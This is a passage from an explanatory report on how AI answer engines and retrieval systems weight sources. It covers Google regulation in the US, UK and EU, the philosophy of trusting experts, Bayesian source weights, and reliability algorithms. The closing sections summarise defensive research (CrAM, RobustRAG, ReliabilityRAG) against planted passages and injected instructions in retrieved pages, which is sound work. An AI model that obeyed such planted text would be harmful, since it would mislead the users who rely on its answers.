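Search results would pass on even more of Google's judgement of authority, because their order already reflects it. Under a five-year licence, a competitor could send Google a query and get back the ranked list of ordinary web results. In the first year, it could do this for up to 40% of its American queries. The share then falls because the court expects competitors to build their own search systems.

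This may be of limited use to an answer engine, because queries must come from human users in the United States and the judgment excludes "synthetic queries". If rewritten queries count as synthetic, an answer engine could send Google the user's original question but not the searches it would normally run.

The judgment extends to AI companies. In its *Memorandum Opinion* (2025), the court explained that the judgment covers generative AI products so that Google's dominance in search would not carry over to them. A product counts only if one of its main functions is answering questions on a wide range of topics. The court said OpenAI, Microsoft and DuckDuckGo should have no trouble renewing their status as qualified competitors each year. The judgment could change what rival engines build their answers from, but it leaves them and Google free to weight sources as they like.

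In May 2026 Mehta refused to suspend the orders during Google's appeal, because data sharing was still months away and nobody could yet identify concrete harm. According to MLex's *Google denied move to stay judgment in US DOJ search monopoly suit* (2026), the Justice Department must give 45 days' notice before any competitor gets access, so that Google can ask again for a suspension. The department and a group of states are also appealing, as Bloomberg Law's *Google’s ‘Home Run’ in US Antitrust Case Now Faces DOJ Appeal* (2026) reported. Both sides have asked the appeals court to hear them as soon as 9 December, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*.

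### Fair ranking and opt-outs in the UK

British rules deal with AI answers more directly. In October 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) designated Google as having strategic market status in general search, which lets the CMA set rules for Google's conduct. The CMA has since imposed one rule on ranking and another on the use of publishers' content.

From 17 December 2026, the CMA's *Notice under section 19(1) of the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act* requires Google to use objective criteria to rank ordinary search results and the results shown within AI Overviews and AI Mode. Google may not consider whether a publisher advertises with it, has some other commercial deal with it, has used its legal rights against it, or has opted out of AI features. In Britain, Google therefore can't lawfully give a publisher a higher position among the sources in an AI Overview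 in return for a licence.

The part about opt-outs is relevant to the unexplained finding by Grossman and colleagues that AI Overviews were less likely to cite sites that block Google-Extended. The block may not be the cause, since publishers that use it differ from others in many ways. But if Google were taking the block into account in its ranking, it would have to stop doing so for British users.

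The rule lets Google decide how much weight to give authority, and "objective" doesn't mean accurate. In the simple scoring formula used earlier, a weight of 0.1 ranked the seller first, while a weight of 0.3 ranked the health agency first. Either weight could comply with the rule, as long as Google applied it to everyone.

Google would have to give notice of some changes, however. It must publish enough information about how it ranks results, and announce a change 30 business days ahead if publishers could do something to soften its effect. It must give 15 business days' notice of other changes that may shift rankings significantly, but only those "which Google can explain". If Google retrains a ranking model and health agencies drop in the rankings for reasons its engineers can't identify, the duty to give notice may not apply.

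If at least 50 publishers complain about a change within 30 business days of its taking effect, Google must pass the details to the CMA. Publishers that Google has manually excluded from its index can use a dispute settlement process. The rule doesn't cover advertisements, and its wording is less clear about how far it governs the sentences that a model writes, as opposed to the results shown with them.

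The second rule is the CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026), imposed on 3 June 2026. Google must let publishers keep content that it collected for search out of its generative AI. The opt-out covers training, including fine-tuning, and grounding, which means giving a model retrieved text to base an answer on. It applies to AI Overviews, AI Mode and services outside Search, such as the Gemini app. Google may not lower a publisher's ranking in ordinary results for using these controls. It must also take reasonable steps to attribute content clearly and accurately in its AI features.

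For AI features in Search, publishers will be able to withhold a single page or a whole directory. The newspaper could keep its investigations out of AI Overviews and leave its recipes in. Google told the CMA that page-level control would take the full nine-month implementation period, according to PPC Land, a marketing trade publication. Many publishers also wanted separate switches for AI Overviews and AI Mode, but the CMA was not convinced that controls needed to be more detailed than those it had chosen.

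Both rules apply only to Google. OpenAI and Perplexity can weight sources in Britain without following either of them.

### Data sharing and transparency in the EU

Under the Digital Markets Act, the European Union has also ordered Google to share search data. The European Commission set the terms on 16 July 2026 and decided that providers of AI chatbots with a search function can apply for the data. According to the Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, Google must offer anonymised records of what people searched for, which results they saw, where those results ranked and what they clicked on. Recipients may use the records to improve their ranking and retrieval, including the searches that chatbots base their answers on, but not to train general-purpose AI models or systematically copy Google's results.

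As in the American case, Google does not have to share its algorithms. But a record of how pages ranked across many queries reveals much about which publishers Google favours. It would reveal less about obscure subjects, because Google must protect privacy by removing queries that contain rare terms, which may well include "marrowleaf". Google's original method was far stricter and removed between 90% and 100% of unique queries.

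Sharing is due to start in January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026). Google has challenged the order in court and asked the court to suspend it in the meantime, according to The News International's *Google challenges EU ruling that could open its search services to rivals* (2026).

A week after the data decision, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision* (2026) found that Google Search had broken the same act by ranking Google's own services more favourably than others, including its services for comparing prices and finding flights, trains and hotels. The EU fined Google's parent company, Alphabet, €890 million in total for this and for restrictions on app developers, according to Law360's *Google Fined €890M By EU For Restricting Competition*. Because the case is about a company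 favouring its own services, it offers little guidance on choosing between a health agency, a newspaper and a seller when Google owns none of them.

In December 2025, the Commission opened a separate antitrust investigation into AI Overviews and AI Mode. It is examining whether Google uses publishers' content in these features without fair payment, and whether publishers can refuse only by giving up their place in Search. The British publisher rule addresses much the same complaint.

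The EU's main duty to explain rankings comes from a 2019 regulation on fairness for businesses that depend on online platforms, which predates all of these engines. It requires search engines to publish the main parameters that determine ranking and their relative importance, but not to reveal their algorithms. The Commission proposed repealing the regulation in November 2025. The regulation's definition of a search engine covers services that search, in principle, all websites and return results "in any format", which could include a written answer. The Digital Markets Act uses the same definition, and the Commission has now accepted under that act that chatbots with search can count as search engines. This strengthens the argument that companies such as OpenAI must publicly explain what makes one source rank above another for as long as the duty remains in force.

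## When a source's authority is good evidence

A developer can instruct an engine to prefer official sources on health, but this improves the answers only if official sources are more often right. An engine that can't check the facts can't easily check whether official sources are more reliable, either. Philosophers have long discussed the same problem in people who rely on experts.

### Relying on experts without being able to check them

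*Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) starts with a list of things Hardwig believes without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. He could imagine gathering the evidence for any one of them, but not for all. Instead, he has good reasons to believe that someone else has good reasons. Scientists are in the same position. Hardwig's example is a 1983 particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. One group of physicists and technicians spent about 60 person-years analysing roughly a third of the data.

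Hardwig concludes that a rational layperson should usually defer to experts, except where there is reason to suspect bias or bad faith. A layperson can also rank experts by asking other experts, but that only lengthens the chain of trust, which has to end with someone who has the evidence. PageRank and TrustRank pass trust along chains of links in a similar way, but neither formula requires a chain to end with someone who has studied marrowleaf.

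In a later paper, Hardwig described this kind of trust as blind. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, replied that it need not be. Novices who lack an expert's reasons may still have their own reasons for trusting one expert over another. Goldman therefore concentrated on the harder case, in which two supposed experts disagree and the novice can't judge the subject. He also distinguished having a reputation as an expert from being one, which requires a large stock of true beliefs and the skill to answer new questions. This distinction is close to the one between source authority and source reliability.

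*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* distinguishes two ways of deciding whom to believe. You can assess the question yourself, or you can assess the people answering it. A language model is not a complete novice, and one that has absorbed a lot of pharmacology can attempt both. With a plant as obscure as marrowleaf, though, it mostly has to judge the sources.

### Goldman's five kinds of evidence

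Goldman lists five kinds of evidence a novice might have: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, third-party appraisals of the experts, the experts' interests and biases, and their track records. Ranking signals and language models can capture some of these much better than others.

A novice usually can't check the technical claims in an argument, but may notice that one expert answers every objection and the other doesn't. Goldman counts this as a sign of greater expertise, though not a conclusive one. Links don't record this sign, but a model can detect it if the relevant text is in its context. The pharmacist's explanation, thirty replies down, may not be. Even when the text is included, the older models that Wan and colleagues tested responded more to a text's relevance than to its references.

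Ranking signals best capture agreement and third-party appraisals. A link usually shows that someone thought a page worth visiting, and a quality rater's score is an appraisal by a trained outsider, but neither the linker nor the rater needs to know anything about herbs. Goldman treats credentials as a special case of appraisal, since established experts award them. The pharmacist has a credential, but a username doesn't show it. A model can also check whether the retrieved pages agree, and it has learned publishers' reputations in training.

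Readers can often discover a source's interests more easily than its expertise. Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on cancer drugs, in which 38% of the studies funded by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. Companies may choose to fund work on more promising drugs, so bias may not explain the whole gap, but a gap that large is a good reason to ask who paid. The marrowleaf seller's page shows a model that its owner sells marrowleaf, but there is much less evidence of that interest if the seller has secretly paid for an article on a neutral-looking health site. In *Living with Ignorance*, Guerrero asks what we should do when we don't know which experts are biased, and suggests that we are in this situation much of the time.

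Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence. He argues that a novice who can't judge an expert's present claims can still judge some past ones, because many claims become easy to check later. In 2001 only an astronomer could say whether Santa Fe would have a solar eclipse on 22 April 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether it happens. The links to a page and its current text don't contain a source's track record, so someone has to save the old claims and check them, as the imaginary checkers did for the newspaper and the health agency.

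Some philosophers doubt that expert status is worth much as evidence, even setting aside the difficulty of measuring it. Mizrahi's *Arguments from Expert Opinion and Persistent Bias* draws on evidence that experts' judgements under uncertainty are not significantly more likely to be true than novices'. That evidence doesn't apply to a pharmacist recalling a well-documented interaction, because the judgement isn't made under uncertainty. It probably does apply when the pharmacist guesses what an unstudied herb will do, and the licence should then count for less.

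### How much weight a source deserves

Suppose the question is whether marrowleaf interacts with blood thinners, and a source gives the right answer with probability *p*, whichever answer is right. By Bayes' theorem, a "yes" from this source changes the odds that the interaction is real as follows:

odds after = odds before × *p*/(1 − *p*).

A "no" divides the odds by the same ratio. If several sources are independent, their ratios multiply. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition:

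ln(odds after) = ln(odds before) + Σ ± ln(*p*ᵢ/(1 − *p*ᵢ)),

with a plus for each source that says yes and a minus for each that says no. The weight of a source is therefore ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). It is 0 for a source that is right half the time, 0.41 at 60%, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. At 40% it is −0.41, so a "yes" from that source is evidence for "no".

*Consistency of weighted majority votes* (2013) credits Nitzan and Paroush with proving in 1982 that a vote with these weights is the best possible rule if the sources are independent and their accuracies are known. Giving every source one vote can be much worse. If an engine consults one source that is right 90% of the time and two that are each right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 79% of the time. The engine would do better to follow the best source alone. The weighted vote does this because the best source's weight, 2.20, is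 more than twice the 0.41 given to each of the others.

This is the strongest theoretical argument for weighting by authority, but it supports weighting by *p*, so authority helps only as far as it tracks *p*. The calculation also needs the source's *p* for the kind of claim in question, not for everything the source publishes.

It assumes, too, that the source is equally accurate when the true answer is yes and when it is no. The marrowleaf seller isn't. Suppose nine in ten supplements are safe and the seller calls every one of them safe. The seller is then right 90% of the time, and the formula gives a weight of 2.20. But the seller would have said "safe" in any case, so the statement is no evidence at all. Dietrich, in *General representation of epistemically optimal procedures*, uses a more general weight that handles this:

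ln( *P*(statement | claim true) / *P*(statement | claim false) ).

For the seller, both probabilities are 1, and the weight is ln 1 = 0.

Dietrich's version also covers sources that decline to answer. The health agency says that the evidence on marrowleaf is too thin to judge. If it would be equally likely to say so whether or not the plant is safe, its statement also has a weight of 0, however high the agency's authority. Readers can usefully learn from the page how little anyone knows, but this shouldn't change their estimate of the risk.

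### Six sources or six copies

Suppose six independent sources, each right 60% of the time, say that marrowleaf interacts with blood thinners, and one source that is right 90% of the time says it doesn't. The six have a combined weight of 6 × 0.405 = 2.43, against 2.20 for the one. If the odds were even at the start, the probability of an interaction is now 56%. With five such sources it would be 46%, so it takes six of these weaker sources to outweigh the strong one.

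If the six are copies of a single forum post, they count as one source, and the probability of an interaction is 14% however many copies there are.

Goldman proves the general point with the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever the guru believes. Suppose a second source repeats what a first has said. The repetition is extra evidence only if

*P*(second says yes | first says yes, claim true) > *P*(second says yes | first says yes, claim false).

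The second source can fail this test without being a perfect copy. A website that repeats 80% of the guru's claims, whether true or false, adds nothing. But if a newspaper repeats 80% of the true claims and only 40% of the false ones, because its reporter calls a pharmacist first, its agreement adds ln 2 = 0.69. That is more than an independent source at 60% would add, so checking a claim before repeating it can be as valuable as finding it out separately.

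By this standard, counting repetitions of a text is a mistake. All 13 models made it when Schuster and colleagues showed them the same table twice. Counting the sites that agree is better but still unreliable, because five sellers may each have reworded one press release. Goldman thinks that even experts who never influence each other directly have often been influenced by the same third expert. He would not advise a novice to side with creationists over evolutionary scientists just because the creationists were more numerous. He assumes that creationists depend more heavily on the leaders of their movement, so each additional creationist adds less evidence.

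### Links as votes

Search engines count links, which resemble votes more than copied sentences do. The French mathematician the Marquis de Condorcet gave a classic argument for trusting votes in 1785. He showed that if voters choose between two answers independently, and each is right with the same probability above one half, the majority becomes more reliable as the group grows and approaches certainty. If each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 75% of the time in a group of 11 and 98% of the time in a group of 101. If each voter is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right 25% of the time in the smaller group and 2% of the time in the larger one.

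Masterton, Olsson and Angere (2016), in *Linking as voting*, proved similar theorems for the web. In their basic model, each page has some level of importance, and every other page links to it independently, with a probability that depends on that importance. By the law of large numbers, the share of pages that link to a page approaches this probability as the web grows. If more important pages are more likely to be linked to, a ranking by number of links will come to match the ranking by importance, and so will a ranking by PageRank.

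A single link can be very weak evidence. Suppose each page has a 3% chance of linking to the health agency and a 2% chance of linking to the seller. If there are 100 other pages, the agency has more links than the seller just under 60% of the time. If there are 10,000, it almost always does.

One objection concerns competence, because "importance" in the theorem can be any quality that attracts links. If people link to pages because they are entertaining, a larger web makes it more certain that the most entertaining pages rank first. The high PageRank of the gossip sites that Dong and colleagues examined is consistent with this. There is some evidence that people also link to sites they trust. *Can Consumers Trust Web-Based Information About Celiac Disease?* found that nonprofit sites about the disease had a significantly higher median PageRank than commercial ones, and suggested that people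 who run other sites may consider the nonprofit sites more reliable. But this compares types of publisher, so it doesn't show whether the pages with more links were more accurate.

The other objection is that links are not independent. People link to pages they have come across, and they are more likely to come across pages that already have many links. In a pure rich-get-richer model, a page's chance of getting each new link is proportional to the number of links it already has, so a page that gets lucky early can keep its lead, and link counts need not track quality.

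Masterton and Olsson (2018), in *PageRank's Ability to Track Webpage Quality*, accepted much of this. The earlier assumptions failed to reproduce the structure of the real web, in which a few pages have enormous numbers of links. Attraction to popularity is probably the main cause of that structure, so they simulated webs in which both popularity and quality attract links. In some of these webs, the structure was realistic and PageRank still tracked quality, which they describe as a partial vindication. This answers the claim that popularity effects must ruin the argument, but only measurement can show whether the real web has a suitable mixture of the two.

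A page's age adds to the problem. *Ranking nodes in growing networks* (Mariani, Medo and Zhang, 2015) found that realistic effects of time make PageRank fail to identify the most valuable pages or other items under a broad range of conditions. Results on real data broadly agreed with the paper's model. The newspaper's article on marrowleaf came out this spring, so it has had far less time to collect links than the agency's page.

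Voters who never communicate can still be wrong together if they share evidence, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains. Suppose everyone who writes about marrowleaf relies on the same forty-person trial, and there is a 20% chance that the trial is misleading. A majority of a million writers could then be right at most 80% of the time, because adding writers doesn't add trials. Writers may be competent on average across many questions and still be mostly wrong on those where the evidence is misleading. The encyclopedia includes a modified theorem that allows for this, in which larger groups still do better, but their accuracy levels off at a limit set by the quality of the shared evidence.

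### When authority misleads

A high *p* in one field doesn't carry over to another. *Experts and consensus*, a chapter in an open textbook, gives the example of a world-class physicist offering advice on children's medicine. In a well-known real case, the chemist and Nobel laureate Linus Pauling promoted large doses of vitamin C as a treatment for cancer, but controlled trials at the Mayo Clinic found no benefit. Using a single authority score for a whole website can lead to the same error, since a newspaper's political reporting and its supplement reviews get the same score. Khan and colleagues found that language models avoid this error to some extent.

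Expertise in the right field is also weak evidence when the field has little reliable knowledge of the question. The first of Mark Battersby's proposed critical questions for judging sources is whether the claim comes from "an appropriate and reliable domain of knowledge". Hardly anyone has studied marrowleaf, so even a leading expert on herbal medicine may be only slightly more accurate than chance about it.

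The reverse error is to give a reliable speaker too little weight. In her 2007 book *Epistemic Injustice*, the philosopher Miranda Fricker calls this error testimonial injustice when it results from prejudice about who the speaker is. One of her main examples is from the novel *To Kill a Mockingbird*, in which a white jury in 1930s Alabama refuses to believe Tom Robinson, a Black man who is telling the truth. The jurors wrong him, and they also reach a false verdict because they ignore good evidence.

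*Epistemic interdependence or epistemic hierarchy* (2023) discusses ACT UP, the AIDS activist group, as a marginalised group that successfully challenged credentialed experts on highly technical questions. It adds that such successes probably require a great deal of organisation and will be narrow in scope. A patient who posts once on a forum has no such organisation. If few people link to patients' accounts and models have learned to avoid forums, an engine can reproduce the low credibility patients already had, even when no prejudiced person is involved in the particular answer.

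An engine that gives the marrowleaf pharmacist the weight of an average forum user may lack evidence of the pharmacist's training, in which case the low weight is not unjust in Fricker's sense. The loss can still be large. If the pharmacist is right 90% of the time and the average user 60%, the engine gives the warning a weight of 0.41 when it should be 2.20.

Signals of authority can also become unreliable once people set out to produce them. Goldman cites the legal scholar Scott Brewer's warning that an expert's demeanour is an especially poor guide where there is a lucrative market for it. American trials create such a market, because lawyers can hire and coach witnesses who sound sure of themselves.

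The general weight formula shows how a signal loses its value. Suppose 80% of reliable health pages and 20% of unreliable ones name a doctor as reviewer, which gives the name a weight of ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. If sellers learn that engines favour such pages and add doctors' names until 80% of unreliable pages have one, the weight falls to ln(0.8/0.8) = 0, because the name no longer separates reliable pages from unreliable ones. Signals that are hard to fake, such as a record of fifty correct claims that takes years to build, should last longer than a doctor's name, which a seller can add in a minute.

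### Why authority is still worth using

Despite these failures, it still makes sense to consider authority, because checking everything would take too much work. An engine that retrieved 26 pages with 20 checkable claims each would need 520 checks for one answer. Most of the checks would also mean consulting other pages, and the engine would have to decide whether to trust those. Hardwig argued that someone who insisted on thinking independently about everything would have cruder and less reliable beliefs than someone who deferred.

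Professional fact-checkers also rely on what others say about a source. Stanford researchers Sam Wineburg and Sarah McGrew watched ten fact-checkers, ten historians and 25 undergraduates evaluate unfamiliar websites. The historians and students tended to stay on a site and study its design, references and "About" page. The fact-checkers soon left the site and opened new tabs to find out who was behind it, a habit the researchers called lateral reading.

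In one task, fact-checkers, historians and students compared two professional-looking websites. One belonged to the American Academy of Pediatrics, the main professional body for American children's doctors, and the other to the American College of Pediatricians, a much smaller conservative group that had split from it. All the fact-checkers judged the Academy more reliable, but many of the historians were unsure and most of the students preferred the College.

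In Goldman's terms, the fact-checkers were looking for outside appraisals and evidence of interests. Unlike counting links, their method can distinguish criticism from endorsement. If a journalist links to the seller's list to criticise it, the basic PageRank formula raises the list's score, but a fact-checker who reads the article will trust the list less. Fact-checkers can also ask whether two critics did their own research, which a count of links doesn't show.

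Lateral reading would help little with the pharmacist in the forum thread, because nobody else has written about that username. Checking the explanation would be more useful. Suppose the pharmacist says that marrowleaf contains a particular compound that slows the breakdown of a common blood thinner. An engine could look up the compound in a reference work on drug interactions. If the reference work confirms the effect, and another source confirms that marrowleaf contains the compound, the warning no longer depends on whether the poster is really a pharmacist.

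## Algorithms that weight sources by estimated reliability

The best weight for a source depends on how often it is right. If several sources answer the same questions, their pattern of agreement gives information about which ones are reliable, which partly avoids the need to check their past claims. In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene showed how to use this information for doctors who had recorded different answers about the same patients.

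### Scoring sources without an answer key

These methods are called truth discovery. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2015) describes them as combining noisy information from many sources by estimating the reliability of each. Most repeatedly guess the true answers using the current source weights, then score each source against those guesses and update the weights. Google's Knowledge-Based Trust also worked this way.

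Suppose a program puts four questions to the websites of the health agency, the newspaper and the marrowleaf seller, with these made-up answers:

| Question | Agency | Newspaper | Seller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does St John's wort weaken the contraceptive pill? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Can kava damage the liver? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Has a certain ginseng brand been recalled? | No (outdated page) | Yes | Yes |
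| What daily dose did the marrowleaf trial use? | No answer | 300 mg | 500 mg |

In the first round every source has a weight of 1. "Yes" wins the first three questions and the fourth is a tie, so the program leaves it out for now. The newspaper matches all three winning answers, while the agency and the seller match two each. One way to turn a source's match rate *w* into a weight is

*v* = *N* · *w* − 1,

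where *N* is the number of sources and therefore the largest number of different answers they could give. The newspaper's weight becomes 3 × 1 − 1 = 2, and the other two get 3 × 2/3 − 1 = 1.

In the second round, these weights break the tie in favor of the newspaper's 300 mg over the seller's 500 mg, by 2 to 1. The other answers stay the same. The newspaper now matches four answers out of four, the agency two out of three and the seller two out of four, so the weights become 2, 1 and 0.5. A third round would change nothing. The procedure has reduced the seller's influence without anyone checking the facts.

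The method fails if sources copy each other. If the agency were replaced with a second seller that copies the first, the sellers would outvote the newspaper two to one on the St John's wort and dose questions. They would then match every answer the method treats as true and get a weight of 2 each, while the newspaper's weight would fall to 0.5. Further rounds would not correct the mistake.

TruthFinder, which Xiaoxin Yin, Jiawei Han and Philip Yu developed in the late 2000s, applied the idea to websites that contradict each other, such as online bookshops that list different authors for the same book. Each site that states a fact adds −ln(1 − *t*) to the fact's score, where *t* is the site's estimated trustworthiness. A site at 0.9 adds 2.30 and a site at 0.5 adds 0.69, so four sites that are right half the time outweigh one that is right nine times in ten. On a yes-or-no question, the log-odds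 weight would give those four sites no influence. In a useful refinement, TruthFinder lets similar facts support each other, so a shop that lists two of a book's three authors counts partly in favour of the full list.

Dawid and Skene's older method estimates each source's error rate separately for each true answer, instead of estimating a single accuracy for the source. This makes it better at handling a seller that calls every supplement safe, because it can learn to ignore that seller.

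It is hard to say which method works best. *From Appearance to Essence* (2017) compares twelve of them and points out that researchers usually have correct answers for only a small part of their data. Its experiments on artificial data show that having so few correct answers biases comparisons between methods.

### Weighted votes in retrieval

Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024) applied truth discovery to retrieval-augmented generation in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*. Their system, RA-RAG, estimates source reliability in advance, using the same two steps and weight formula as the example above. It needs documents sorted by source and a set of questions that multiple sources address, but no human fact-checkers.

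To answer a question, RA-RAG searches one source at a time, starting with the one it rates most reliable. It retrieves that source's most relevant documents and has a language model answer from them alone. If the source has nothing relevant, or if a checking program finds that the documents don't support the answer, RA-RAG records the answer as "I don't know". It continues down the list until it has a fixed number of usable answers, four in the main experiments. A second program groups answers that mean the same thing, such as "11/2018" and "November 2018", and RA-RAG returns the answer from the group with the largest total weight.

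Stopping at four sources greatly reduces the number of tokens (pieces of text, roughly word-sized) used, with little loss of accuracy. With 1,000 simulated sources and GPT-4o-mini, querying all of them used about 627,000 tokens per question and gave 78.0% accuracy. Querying the first four with something relevant used about 5,400 tokens and gave 76.8%. Choosing the four most reliable sources without checking for relevance gave only 68.9%, because a reliable source may have nothing on the topic.

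On a yes-or-no question, *N* in the formula should be 2. A source that is right 90% of the time then gets a weight of 0.8 and correctly outweighs two sources that are each right 60% of the time, which have a combined weight of 0.4. If a system with nine sources used *N* = 9 for the same question, the better source would get 7.1 and the two weaker ones a combined 8.8, so the weaker sources would win. Hwang and colleagues note that *N* can be capped when there are many sources.

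In a harsher test with nine sources, some were right 90% of the time and the others only 10%. Majority voting performed much worse once more than four sources were unreliable, while RA-RAG held up well. RA-RAG can't hold up against every set of unreliable sources. If most of them gave the same false answers, it would treat those answers as true, as happened with the copying seller, so the false answers in the simulation presumably didn't always match.

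Hwang and colleagues also tried the estimation step on real claims by two politicians and an account on X that posts breaking news. The program turned each claim into a yes-or-no question and searched the top 20 Google News results for evidence.

| Source | Claims | Actually true | Estimated reliability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 388 | 16.5% | 17.5% |
| Politician B | 104 | 60.6% | 53.9% |
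| Account on X | 244 | 73.8% | 66.0% |

These estimates are good, but they depend on which news sources Google chooses, and the results for well-known politicians may well include articles by fact-checkers. The method is harder to apply to specialised topics with few references, as the researchers acknowledge, and would be very hard to apply to Marrowleaf.

The scores also reflect a source's past accuracy, which may not continue. Hwang and colleagues mention the danger that a hacked account with a good rating could suddenly spread falsehoods. Even without hacking, a supplement seller could publish accurate pages on fifty common herbs, earn a high weight, and lie only about the product it sells.

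### Giving credibility scores to the model

RA-RAG chooses the final answer by a vote instead of leaving the choice to the language model. Other methods let the model read all the documents together but instruct or force it to rely on some more than others.

The simplest method puts a label such as "high credibility" next to each document in the prompt. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) found in *Not All Contexts Are Equal* that the models of the time made limited use of such labels, so they trained models to follow them. They assembled about 15,000 examples with documents labelled as high, medium or low credibility. They gave GPT-3.5 the correct answer to each question and had it write an explanation that referred to the labels, then trained the models to produce similar explanations.

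For their tests, the researchers computed labels from three things: relevance *R* and source reliability *S*, each on a scale from 1 to 3, and the document's age *T*. The formula was

credibility = min( max(*R* − ⌊*T*/threshold⌋, 1), *S* ),

where the half-brackets mean rounding down. Suppose the threshold is one year. The health agency's page on marrowleaf has a relevance of 2 and is three years old, so its first term is 1 and it gets a low label despite its excellent source score of 3. The seller's list is fresh and highly relevant but has a source score of 1, so it gets a low label too. Because the formula takes the lower of the two terms, the model can't tell an old official page from a new advertisement.

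In the test with fake news, between half and three quarters of the articles for each question were fakes written by language models. Mistral-7B, a small open-weight model, scored 0.20 without reliability labels, 0.32 with them and 0.61 after training. Every fake had a low reliability label, so even the trained model was far from ignoring all the low-rated articles. Today's models probably follow labels better without special training, but these results can't show by how much.

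*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) instead intervenes inside the model, changing how much each document influences the text it writes. A language model assigns attention weights to the tokens in its context, which determine how much each one contributes to the next step. Many components called attention heads do this in parallel. CrAM rescales the documents' credibility scores so that the highest becomes 1 and the lowest 0, multiplies the attention weights on each document's tokens by that document's score, and adjusts the results so that they add up to 1 again.

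Suppose the marrowleaf pages have scores of 10 (agency), 8 (newspaper), 4 (forum) and 1 (seller). The rescaled scores are 1, 0.78, 0.33 and 0. If a head originally divided its attention 10%, 20%, 30% and 40% between the pages in that order, the new shares are 28%, 44%, 28% and 0%. The rescaling is relative, so the lowest-scoring page always drops to zero in the affected heads. With scores of 10, 9.8 and 9.5, the page scoring 9.5 would lose all its attention in those heads despite being nearly as reliable as the others by the same estimate.

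CrAM changes only the attention heads that contribute most to wrong answers. To find them, the researchers took 100 questions with one fake document each, reduced each head's attention to that document, and measured how much the probability of the false answer fell. Changing every head instead cut one model's accuracy on a set of questions from Google users from 36.9% to 22.4%.

The benefit depends heavily on how accurate the scores are. With four genuine documents and one fake, Llama3-8B answered 16.0% of the questions correctly without protection, 30.7% with scores from GPT-3.5, and 36.9% with perfect scores. Simply removing the documents that GPT-3.5 scored low gave 26.6%. The result with perfect scores was even higher than the 33.1% the model achieved with no fake document. Deng and colleagues suspect that some fakes revealed the right answer by denying it, as in a claim that Einstein,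 not Röntgen, won the first Nobel Prize in Physics.

An operator needs access to the model's internal weights to use CrAM. A pharmacy chain that rents a commercial model couldn't use it, but the model's developer could.

Both methods leave open where good scores would come from. Pan and colleagues gave reputable news sites a high source score, but Hwang and colleagues object that many sources have no clear reputation and that reputation needn't match accuracy. They also object to having a language model score documents from memory, because systems retrieve documents to make up for the model's inadequate memory.

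Newer work hasn't settled how to estimate reliability. In *ReliableRAG* (2026), a small commercial model, GLM-4-Flash, rated the credibility of both documents and single facts. It scored 0.86 for whole documents but only 0.67 for single facts, on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Many answers depend on a single fact, such as whether a plant interacts with a drug. *CrEst* (2025) estimates credibility from how closely documents agree in meaning, which avoids manual labels but would presumably favour five rewordings of one press release. *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) uses reliability values set by hand. These made results worse for some queries, and the experiments did not test attacks that put a trusted source's label on misleading text.

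### Limiting the influence of any one page

Without trustworthy reliability scores, an engine can still limit the damage one bad page does. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu et al., 2024) describes RobustRAG, a system that gives every retrieved passage the same weight. A language model answers the question from each passage separately, so a malicious passage can spoil only the answer based on it, and the system then combines the answers.

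On multiple-choice questions it takes a majority vote. The leading answer is guaranteed to win if its lead among the genuine pages is larger than the number of planted pages, whatever the planted pages contain. Suppose an attacker can plant one page among ten. If the other nine split 5 to 3 to 1, the attacker can raise the second answer only to 4, and the first still wins. If they split 5 to 4, the attacker can force a tie, so there is no guarantee.

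For open questions, where two correct answers may use different words, RobustRAG extracts keywords from each answer. With ten answers and the settings for short replies, it keeps a keyword only if at least two answers contain it, which excludes any word that appears only in the attacker's answer. The model then writes the final reply from the remaining keywords, without seeing any of the passages. A second version has the model predict the next word separately from each passage and adds up the probabilities.

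RobustRAG with Mistral-7B answered 71% of news quiz questions correctly when not under attack, about the same as ordinary retrieval at 69%. For 38% of the questions, the researchers could prove that no single planted passage would make the answer wrong. In trials with two known attacks, accuracy stayed at 72%. The 38% figure is lower because it counts only questions on which every possible attack must fail, including attacks nobody has invented. The guarantee fails once there are as many planted passages as useful ones, and it doesn't cover pages that contain honest mistakes.

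Reducing pages to keywords also loses information. The keyword version of RobustRAG lowered Mistral-7B's score on short biographies from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100. RobustRAG took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long as ordinary retrieval, depending on the task and version.

RobustRAG ignores search rank because attackers can manipulate it. A year later, three of the same researchers took nearly the opposite view with a new system. *ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) argues that a defence should use search rank because search companies have spent two decades fighting manipulation, so getting a page to the top is hard.

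ReliabilityRAG also begins by generating a separate answer from each document. A program compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. The system then looks for the largest set of documents whose answers have no contradictions, which for ten documents means trying 1,024 combinations. If two sets are equally large, it chooses the one with higher-ranked documents. The model that writes the final answer receives only the documents in the chosen set, so nothing has to be reduced to keywords.

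The table gives results for GPT-4o-mini with ten documents. In the attack tests, one of the ten contained planted instructions. Quiz results are percentages of correct answers, and biographies are scored out of 100.

| System | Quiz: no attack | Quiz: first page attacked | Quiz: tenth page attacked | Biographies: no attack | Biographies: tenth page attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary retrieval | 77 | 49 | 64 | 81.0 | 9.8 |
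| RobustRAG | 71 | 68 | 70 | 61.2 | 61.4 |
| ReliabilityRAG | 76 | 70 | 76 | 80.1 | 79.0 |

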